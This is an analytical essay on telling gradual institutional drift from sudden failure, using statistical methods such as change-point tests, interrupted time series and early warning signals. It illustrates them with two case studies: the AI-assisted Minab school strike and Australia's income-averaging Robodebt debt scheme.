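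### Two histories with the same total

Suppose the agency's wrongful refusals rose from 0.8% of claims to 2.0% over 24 months. They could have risen by an equal amount each month, or stayed at 0.8% for a year, jumped to 2.0% at the start of month 13 and stayed there. The agency decides about 5 million claims in two years, and in either case it wrongly refuses about 70,000 people.

The total therefore cannot separate the two histories. Annual figures are not much better, because any two points fit a straight line as well as a step. The agency needs to divide the period more finely. If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen claims a month, or 2,400 every half-year, they should find roughly these numbers of wrongful refusals:

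| Months | Steady rise | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 22 | 19 |
| 7–12 | 30 | 19 |
| 13–18 | 37 | 48 |
| 19–24 | 45 | 48 |

Most of the useful information comes from the middle year, because the two histories predict nearly the same counts at the beginning and end. Chance alone typically moves these counts by four to seven, so someone who looked at a single half-year could be misled even by the difference between 30 and 19.

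A better method uses every month. Let s be the number of errors that the jump predicts for a month, l the number that the steady rise predicts, and x the number that reviewers find. The investigator adds up

x · ln(s/l)

over the 24 months. Because both histories predict the same total, a positive sum favours the jump and a negative sum favours the steady rise. For month 12 the steady rise predicts 5.5 errors and the jump 3.2, so each error found in that month is 1.7 times as likely under the steady rise. For month 13 the predictions are 5.7 and 8, and each error found is 1.4 times as likely under the jump.

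This sum identifies the right history about 77% of the time with 100 files a month, about 93% with 400, and about 99% with 1,000. These figures are somewhat too high because they assume that the investigator already knows both error rates and the month of any jump. In practice, the investigator must estimate these from the same files.

Drawing all 400 files from refusals also helps here. If a fifth of claims are refused throughout, checking 400 refusals is as informative as checking 2,000 claims of all kinds, and should make a wrong verdict rare even when the investigator has to estimate the date.

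Each month the agency reruns a fixed set of old claims, which can distinguish drift from abrupt failure more quickly if the set is large enough. Suppose it contains 2,000 claims, and the contractor's changes over the two years cause the agent to wrongly refuse 24 more of them. If all 24 change from payment to refusal between two consecutive versions, the software failed abruptly, and if about one changes each month, it drifted. If none change, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps the caseworkers or a change in who is applying.

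### Finding the date of a change

Statisticians can use a change-point test when they don't know when a change occurred. For each possible date, the test fits one error rate to the data before it and another to the data after it, then selects the date where the two rates fit best. It also estimates whether the two rates fit better than a single constant rate by more than chance would explain.

Investigators can easily mistake gradual drift for abrupt failure. If wrongful refusals had risen steadily, the sample of refusals would still almost certainly yield a significant change point, usually near the middle of the period. Two flat levels fit a slope badly, but much better than one flat level. The investigator therefore needs to compare the step with a straight line as well as with no change.

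An interrupted time series suits cases where the log already supplies a date, such as the release of an update in month T. The usual equation is

rate = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T),

where t is the month and D is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend before the release, c is the jump at the release and d is the change in trend afterwards. Under the steady rise, b is about 0.05 percentage points a month and c and d are zero. Under the jump, c is 1.2 points and the two trends are zero.

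The trend terms guard against a common mistake. Under the steady rise, wrongful refusals average 1.09% in the first year and 1.71% in the second, so a manager who compared only these averages would blame a harmless update in month 13 for an increase of 0.6 points. But estimating the trends takes a lot of data. With 400 claims a month, the 95% margin on c is about plus or minus 0.9 points, nearly as large as the jump. Sampling the files from refusals reduces the margin to about 0.4 points.

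The date should come from the log, not the chart, because someone who picks the month with the biggest change will always find a large jump there. Other events in the same month can also mislead the agency. If a large employer closed in the week of the release, the agency needs a second series for comparison, such as claims the old version was still handling.

A more basic use of logs and version histories is to establish the order of events. A setting that an engineer changed in month 14 cannot have caused a rise that began in month 12. But the recorded date is often when someone installed a change, and the change may start to affect decisions later. A version history may also omit the supplier's settings, or a language model that the supplier hosts and updates itself. A log also doesn't show whether a change mattered.

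### Following the steps in between

Investigators use process tracing to connect a change with the harm. They work out what must have happened at each step if a given explanation is true, then look for evidence of it. If the update caused the jump, the wrongful refusals should carry the new version number and be rare among claims that the old version handled. The old version should also approve most of the wrongly refused claims when staff rerun the files. If it does not, the update is probably not to blame, however well the dates match. Process tracing can work with a handful of cases, but it explains only those cases, so investigators still need the statistics to know how many other refusals had the same cause.

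Near misses can show whether danger was growing before anyone was harmed. At the benefits agency, these include refusals that staff cancel during the one-day hold before letters go out. If cancellations rose from 10 to 40 a day in the year before a failure, the causes were probably building up slowly. If they stayed at 10 until the week of the failure, a sudden cause is more likely. Either pattern can mislead, because cancellations also rise when staff check more carefully, and voluntary reports rise when someone shortens the form. Counts the software makes automatically are less affected by such changes, provided nobody has changed what it counts.

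Comparison with similar organisations that did not fail comes closest to a counterfactual. Suppose four regional offices receive the same faulty update on the same morning. Three cancel nearly all the wrong refusals before posting them, and one sends out hundreds. The update cannot be the whole explanation, and the investigator should ask what had changed at the fourth office. If all four sent out hundreds, a slow decline at any one office would matter less as an explanation, although all four might have declined together.

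### Reading the sizes of policy changes

Political scientists have also developed a way to judge whether a government as a whole changes gradually. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, start from an older theory called incrementalism, according to which officials take last year's policy and adjust it a little. In symbols,

P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t),

where P is the policy, for example a budget, and e is this year's adjustment. If the adjustments behave like sums of many small, unrelated influences, they should follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Growth does not alter this. If a growing economy lifts every programme, the percentage changes should still form a bell curve, centred on the growth rate. The typical American programme has grown by about 4% a year since 1947.

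Jones and Baumgartner tested this on federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They adjusted the figures for inflation and put the yearly percentage changes for all the categories into a single histogram. There were about 60 categories, according to *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium*. Compared with a bell curve, the histogram had far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and far more huge ones. Other researchers found the same shape in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

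This shape fits the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then shifts in bursts. Jones and Baumgartner trace the bursts to attention. They argue that officials neglect most of the available information until something makes it impossible to ignore. For example, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared. If officials instead weighed many indicators together and responded in proportion, their decisions would again follow something close to a bell curve.

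Institutions add to the effect because acting through them takes time and effort. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) compared 15 data sets and argued that this "friction" produces long periods of stability interrupted by dramatic changes. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A burst of policy change may therefore follow years of growing pressure, as an earthquake does, and need not have a sudden cause.

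The two invented histories would have very different histograms of monthly changes. The steady rise has 23 changes of about 0.05 points, while the jump has 22 months without change and one change of 1.2 points. But the agency could not see either pattern in its audits, because with 400 files a month, chance alone moves the measured rate by more than half a point from one month to the next. The method works for quantities that an organisation records exactly, such as budgets or software thresholds.

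A histogram's greatest weakness for an overseer is that it discards the order of the changes. A budget that grows by 2% every year doubles in 35 years, but the histogram shows only a cluster of tiny changes slightly to the right of zero. Scholars can miss gradual drift too. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their introduction to a book on institutional change in rich democracies, complain that scholars tend to understate how much has changed or to class every change as a minor adjustment that keeps the existing system going.

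Jones and Baumgartner also claim too much when they write that incrementalism cannot be right if the changes do not follow a bell curve. Their histogram combines many programmes, because no single programme has enough years of data, and combining them can by itself produce a shape that is not a bell curve. Suppose each programme's yearly changes follow a bell curve, but half the programmes are steady, with a standard deviation of 5%, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 30%. The combined histogram then has a kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, of 5.7, compared with 3 for a bell curve. The histogram is therefore weaker evidence for punctuated equilibrium than they suggest, though histories of individual policies also support the theory. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a further dispute among specialists over whether the standard statistic for the histogram's shape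 captures what the theory means. Some critics argue that small adjustments and large bursts are separate features that need separate measures.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed a possible way to detect pressure that can build up unseen before a sudden change. Many systems, such as lakes and fisheries, have a tipping point beyond which they shift quickly into another state. As such a system approaches that point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. One disturbance then runs into the next, so the measurements swing more widely (rising variance) and each resembles the one before it more closely (rising autocorrelation).

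A simple model shows why the two go together. Let x be the distance from normal, and suppose that

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise,

where φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large. At the benefits agency, x might be the backlog. When φ is 0.5, a surge that leaves 1,000 extra claims in the queue shrinks to about 30 after five working days. When φ is 0.9, about 590 remain, and the next surge arrives before staff have dealt with the first. An overloaded office of the kind that Hubbard and colleagues simulated might show this slowing before its error rate jumps.

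Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, object to how researchers have tested early warning signals. Many tests take historical records of systems that collapsed, such as past climate shifts, and check whether the signals appeared beforehand. But a stable system can also collapse by chance, and nobody can tell from the history alone whether that is what happened.

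To see how this affects the tests, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They held its environment constant, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect. In 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more just before these collapses than in a random selection of runs. A population can reach the threshold by chance only through a rapid series of losses, which raises both statistics even though the system's ability to recover has not changed.

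The title refers to a mistake in court. In a 1968 Californian case, an expert calculated that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching a description, and the lower court convicted a man who matched. The chance that an innocent person matches is different from the chance that a matching person is innocent, because a large population may contain several matches. It is easy to make the same error with warning signals. Suppose 5 of 100 offices are approaching a tipping point, and a signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. The signal will appear in 23 offices, but only 4 of them are approaching a tipping point.

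Boettiger and Hastings got better results in the simulation by fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point. This method did not wrongly detect a tipping point in any of the 266 collapses, though they do not claim that it is immune to the problem. It also helps only if the model describes the right kind of tipping point. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they note that variance can rise for unrelated reasons or fail to rise before a real transition, and that some sudden transitions may give no warning.

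The objection concerns how researchers have validated the signals on past collapses, and it does not apply to experiments with repeated trials. Slower recovery seems a good reason for an institution to look more closely at an office, but it is not enough to justify announcing a coming collapse. An office that shows no slowing could still collapse.

### Knowing how the story ended

Investigators usually start work after a failure, when they already know what happened. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reported experiments on how such knowledge affects judgement. Participants read descriptions of events and estimated how likely each possible outcome had been. Those told that an outcome had occurred rated it more likely, whether or not it really had, and they also judged different facts in the description to be relevant. They were largely unaware of this effect, and overestimated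 what they and other people would have known without being told. Fischhoff called the tendency to see a reported outcome as more or less inevitable "creeping determinism".

Hindsight bias can make an abrupt failure look like drift. Once investigators know that an agency failed in June, every complaint, late report and small change since January looks like a step towards that failure. They may also judge that managers ignored obvious warnings, even though the managers saw those warnings among hundreds of false alarms.

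Later research suggests hindsight bias depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% when asked to judge with hindsight and 50% when asked to judge as if they did not know it. Those who answered with hindsight first could still lower their estimates when asked to disregard the outcome. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. Investigators should therefore specify which judgement they want from a witness, and prefer a forecast written at the time to any later memory of it.

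They can also have the records judged by people who don't know the outcome. The agency might remove all mention of the failure from its January–May records, mix them with records from offices and years in which nothing went wrong, and ask outside reviewers which ones should have caused alarm. If the reviewers flag 80% of the records that preceded a failure and 20% of the others, the warning signs were visible at the time. If they flag 80% and 70%, the managers had little chance of telling the two kinds of record apart.

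Including records from offices that did not fail also corrects a second error, that of studying only disasters. Theories of drift in organisations largely make this error. Boettiger and Hastings show that selecting cases because they collapsed can create an apparent warning where no cause was building up. A study of twenty failed agencies might find that all of them had cut their training budgets, but this would mean little if nearly every successful agency had done the same.

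### When the record depends on publicity

Selection can also occur before an investigation begins. Many harms enter the public record only when a journalist, a court or a campaign group takes them up, which distorts both their number and their timing. If a newspaper reveals in March that an agency has wrongly refused people for three years, a chart of news reports will show nothing for three years and then a sudden jump. Tribunal statistics on appeals distort the timing less, but they may not include a January refusal until autumn. To see how fast the harm grew, investigators should count every wrongful refusal in the month the agency made it.

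Niu, whose account of the Chancellor Trap describes how power moves to intermediaries, suspects that capable digital administrations make this problem worse. They may absorb complaints and smooth over failures so well that the public never hears of them. To test this, Niu examined whether the AI Incident Database, which relies on public sources such as news reports, contained any incident for each of ten rich democracies in each year from 2016 to 2024. The main explanatory variable was the country's score the previous year on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how far a government provides its services online. The model compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a steady trend across the years.

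| What Niu estimated | Coefficient on the online service score | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any recorded incident (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80, from ten countries |
| Log-odds of any recorded incident (logit model) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48, from six countries |
| Recorded incidents per million people (log) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80, from ten countries |

The index runs from 0 to 1, so the first coefficient means that a 0.1 rise in a country's score went with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The second means that the same rise went with nearly 50% lower odds. The third is close to zero and imprecise. Niu concludes that digital administration affects whether failures become visible but has no clear effect on how many are reported once any are.

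This evidence is weak. The first result is not significant at the 5% level, and with only ten countries a reasonable 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to 0.1, which includes no effect. The second result just reaches that level, but only because four countries drop out, having had an incident in every year or in none, and standard errors based on six countries are unreliable. The United Nations publishes the index every two years, so the 80 observations also contain fewer than 80 separate measurements of it. Niu describes the third model as covering cases in which an incident was visible, but it uses all 80 observations, apparently including years without any incidents, so it cannot cleanly separate the number of incidents from their visibility. Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe and does not claim to have measured a causal effect.

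Even a precise result would fit more than one explanation. Niu recognises the most obvious alternative, that capable administrations may be safer because they find and fix faults before anyone is hurt. A government that fixes its problems and one that hides them would both have no incidents on record. Niu replies that Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both did harm for long periods with little publicity, in countries with highly digital governments. These cases prove that harm can continue with little public attention, but they cannot show how often this happens, because Niu chose them for having failed.

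Press coverage is another possible explanation. In a separate comparison in Niu's appendix, coordinated market economies, such as Germany, were about 30 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident in a given year than liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, after adjusting for population, income and urbanisation. Most liberal market economies are English-speaking, so the difference may partly reflect which newspapers the database's contributors read. Niu's main model controls for constant differences between countries, but not for changes in coverage over time. During the pandemic, for example, governments moved services online while journalists had other news to cover.

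Independent audits could separate these explanations. Auditors would check random samples of automated decisions against the full files in countries with more and less digital administrations. If the more digital administrations are safer, auditors should find fewer errors there. If Niu is right about visibility, they should find similar error rates even where the numbers of public incidents differ widely.

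## Two cases examined: the Minab school strike and Robodebt

Few institutions keep records as complete as the invented agency's, so investigators of real failures have to work from whatever images, testimony and official papers they can get. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack was over quickly, but its causes had built up for more than a decade. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, began with a datable change in how the government calculated welfare debts, and the harm accumulated for more than four years.

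The evidence is much better for Robodebt than for Minab. A Royal Commission that could compel witnesses examined the scheme and published its findings in 2023, whereas much of what outsiders know about Minab comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters.

### A school beside a naval base

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Washington Post (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. It also found an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017, so signs of a school were publicly visible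 almost nine years before the strike.

These are the best-supported facts in the case, because other people can check the images. American responsibility is nearly as well supported, although the US government has not formally accepted it. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites an official saying that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which ran the war. He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

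Reported death tolls range from 157 to 182. A fact-finding mission of independent experts, set up by the UN Human Rights Council, reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) rounds the mission's figures to more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

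Iranian state media gave a higher number, which news organisations report in two ways. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports 168 deaths in total, most of them children. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, for CNN, reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. OPB reported at least 165 deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites Iranian authorities as reporting at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180.

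### From a database entry to a missile

The account of how the school became a target comes mostly from anonymous sources. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had passed the building to Central Command with a code labelling it as military.

The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019, seven years before the strike, using a tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note without updating the entry. Kaine (2026), a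 letter from a US senator to the defence secretary, also states that the military kept revalidating the school as a target, but the letter relies on public reporting and so does not independently confirm the claim.

Cohen's sources describe a later chance to catch the error, when senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff used to develop targets.

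How useful those alerts were depends on how many targets carried one. If 30 out of 1,000 did, a small team could have rechecked them all in a day or two. If 900 did, the alerts hardly helped anyone choose which targets to recheck, and commanders would have had to delay the attack or cut most of the list to check them all. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that whether Central Command used it is unclear.

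American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That rate, about one target every 86 seconds, left a commander no time to study each site as its turn came. But Kaine's letter refers to preselected target lists, and a country that chooses when to start a war can check its opening list beforehand. At half an hour per target, 63 analysts could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day. The speed of the attack therefore explains why nobody caught the mistake that morning, but it doesn't explain why the mistake was still on the list when the attack began.

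The number of targets struck can also become a proxy for winning. It had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, and O'Connor reports that a conclusive victory still looked remote nearly nine months into the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### Fewer people to ask about civilians

The Pentagon had also lost most of the staff whose job was to prevent harm to civilians. Official documents support this part of the account. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, evaluated a 2022 plan with 11 objectives for reducing civilian harm. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. It had fully completed none by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

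Some of the trouble began before the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed eliminating or shrinking the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision on their proposals by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for a civilian-harm database that was due to start operating in October 2025, and for instructors who trained "red teams", groups that challenge a plan from outside. Under the 2022 plan, red teams were supposed to help keep targets from being misidentified.

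The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Cooper said Central Command's own team had fallen from ten people to one, though ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

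Any claim that these cuts contributed to the strike is an inference. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role. A full team might have looked at satellite images and asked why a naval facility had a playground. Or it might have spent the day on other targets, since ten people could not have studied a thousand sites closely at short notice.

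### What AI contributed

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff develop targets. Early speculation blamed AI for the strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources to dispute this.

Bloomberg's later reporting attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, which would be a case of automation bias. Maven also cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Those reports do not establish that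 Claude suggested the school.

Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab.

The two accounts are compatible. The wrong label came from a database that people had failed to update, and staff working more slowly from the same database could have made the same mistake. Maven probably made it easier to turn many old entries into targets at once, and made each one look like a new recommendation. To test this, the inquiry would need Maven's logs, which should show what staff saw about the school, whether anyone opened the underlying intelligence and how long they spent on it. The inquiry could also check whether the school was already on a target list before Maven recommended it.

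### Two inquiries

The UN mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not strayed from the base next door. This fits the account that the building was wrongly labelled as military, since officers would then have aimed at it deliberately. It does not show that they knew children were inside, though the mission called the school "clearly identifiable". AP reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes describes the crime as making a civilian object the object of an attack. The mission's finding is not binding, and the US government did not answer its requests for information.

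Human Rights Watch points out that the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A serious violation is a war crime if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly. The reports of bypassed warnings therefore bear on whether the strike was a war crime, as well as on how the error happened.

The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October 2026. AP (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry, and Central Command has had an initial report since April. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". In October Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

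Cohen's sources also said that the military had completed two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week but had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. They thought this stage could have run alongside the independent investigation. But an American official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran.

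### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. Staff also use more public information, of the kind that would have shown the school's play area. Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

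These changes directly address the analyst's lost note, because Maven might now detect what the analyst noticed in 2019. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so the wrong label will remain for the next user unless someone fixes the entry. More flags will also do little good if commanders can bypass them, as Cohen's sources said they did before the strike. A stronger rule would take a flagged target off the list until a named officer cleared it.

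Central Command could test the new procedures by planting errors during an exercise. Testers would label a few known schools and clinics as military sites and count how many reached the final list. The result would be more informative than the Pentagon's figure for another new tool, an AI assistant that cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

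### Classifying the strike

The trigger was the decision to attack a long list of targets on one day. If commanders had attacked the same list two years earlier, in February 2024, the school could well have been hit then too, because the database entry would have been just as wrong and the analyst's note just as isolated. Central Command would have had more chance of asking a civilian-harm specialist, but nobody can say whether that would have saved the school. In early 2013, the building was still inside the base, and the military label may have been accurate.

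The main latent condition therefore arose when the building was separated from the base, and it persisted for about ten years. Other weaknesses built up as the imagery aged, the replacement database fell behind schedule and the specialist staff left. This pattern places Minab among the failures that resemble earthquakes. The public evidence is good enough to support that classification, but not to divide the blame between the old entry and the recent decline in checks.

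It is also unclear how unusual the error was. In May, Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions. The monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents that reportedly harmed civilians. Independent analysts could find out whether the school was a rare error or one of many that drew more attention than the rest by checking a random sample of first-day targets against recent imagery.

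### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits in Australia. The government announced it in the May 2015 budget, began using its method that year and moved it online in 2016. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with what employers had reported to the tax office. It relied on a simple calculation called income averaging and used no AI.

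Australian unemployment benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. The tax office's figures usually covered a whole year, so Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

A hypothetical waiter stays on a café's books all year but gets shifts only during the busy half. She earns A$2,000 in each of those 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In the other 13 she earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

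Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. At that income her benefit would fall by half of A$900, which is A$450, leaving A$50. The scheme would conclude that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of

13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

She owes nothing. The only error in the calculation is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the method did most damage to people with irregular work, who are also especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

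### Removing the checks

Before Robodebt, officers at the Department of Human Services reviewed about 20,000 cases a year in which the two sets of records didn't match. They could ask an employer for payroll details before deciding whether a debt existed. When the online system was fully running in late 2016, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. Officers could no longer look into each case, and savings on that scale depended on skipping those individual checks.

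The letters asked people to explain the mismatch, sometimes in earnings from five years earlier. If they did not reply, or couldn't find their old payslips, the department could treat the averaged figures as real and demand repayment. Some never received the letter because it went to an old address. The law still required the government to have evidence of a debt, but in practice recipients had to disprove it.

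This changed effective authority as much as it changed the technology. A mismatch had previously been a reason for an officer to investigate, but now it became the decision unless the recipient could overturn it.

### Years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in December 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission later found that the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and that it stated no new legislation was needed. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed his colleagues to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding.

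From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could have challenged the rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were normally public, but it did not. As a result, the rulings showed the whole scheme to be unlawful but had almost no effect beyond the people who had appealed.

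In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that this use of averaging was unlawful. The department never had the draft finalised. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice had no lawful basis. That month the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt demanded from a woman named Deanna Amato was invalid.

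Niu's description of Robodebt as a harm that continued for a long time with little publicity fits only the scheme's early period. Newspapers were reporting false debts by the end of 2016, and a Senate committee recommended suspending the online system in June 2017. Complaints, appeals and journalists had all worked as fire alarms, but the people with the power to respond let the scheme continue for more than two years after the committee's recommendation.

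### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry. It also described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Two mothers gave evidence about what the scheme had done to their sons, young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

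When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people, an average of just over A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. Some of the people with unlawful debts may really have been overpaid, but income averaging could not establish which ones.

The government began refunding the money in 2020, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Former recipients later sought more, citing evidence from the Royal Commission. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

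The scheme also failed by its supporters' own standard. The government had expected it to save billions, but the Royal Commission's report put its net cost at about A$565 million, not counting the later compensation.

### Classifying Robodebt

If the department had introduced the same method two years earlier, the waiter's false debt would still have been A$5,850, because the error comes from the arithmetic and not from a gradually growing weakness. By the counterfactual test, Robodebt therefore resembles the meteorite, with a sudden cause and slow effects.

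The number of new averaged debts each month increased sharply when the online system replaced the officers' checks. This is a better guide to how the harm began than the total amount unlawfully demanded, which rose month after month for more than four years. A chart of that total could suggest gradual drift, but a running total rises whenever harm continues, whatever began it.

There was some drift before Robodebt's launch. Officers had sometimes averaged income by hand for years, and officials later cited this as support for the scheme. This occasional practice was of doubtful legality, but it had become familiar enough that applying it to hundreds of thousands of people could look like only a change of scale. Under the old practice, however, an officer could make further enquiries, and there were nowhere near as many false debts.

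The cases also differ in whether the warnings reached the people in charge. At Minab, the analyst's note apparently never reached the commanders, so better links between databases might have saved the school. Robodebt's managers had legal advice and tribunal rulings in their own files, so better monitoring would have told them little they did not already have reason to know.

| | Minab | Robodebt |
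|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commanders approved a long target list for the first day of a war | The government made income averaging a routine basis for debts, then automated it |
| Latent conditions | An outdated database entry, unconnected intelligence tools and a loss of civilian-harm staff | Tax data that hid fortnightly earnings, an older habit of averaging by hand and pressure for savings |
| Warnings available | Public satellite images; also, according to unnamed officials, an analyst's note from 2019 and alerts about old intelligence | Legal advice from 2014, tribunal rulings and complaints from 2017, and draft legal advice from 2018, all documented |
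| Who could have stopped it | The Defense Intelligence Agency, by correcting the entry; commanders, by rechecking the target or removing it | Ministers and the heads of the two departments; the tribunal could cancel only the debts that people appealed |
| Evidence that settles the classification | Dated images that show when the label became wrong; the unpublished inquiry's records would show how much the later loss of checks mattered | Debts recalculated from payslips and sorted by date and method, which tie the errors to averaging |

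## How to assign responsibility and correct course

Once investigators know how a failure happened, the institution must decide who should answer for it and who should correct it. At Minab, those who contributed ranged from the people who left an old label in a database to the commanders who approved the target list.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He preferred to judge each person's own contribution, asking whether it made a difference and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming the person at the top, which identifies someone clearly, because that person may have known nothing. He also rejected blaming everyone, because that treats a clerk who objected the same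 as a manager who went ahead.

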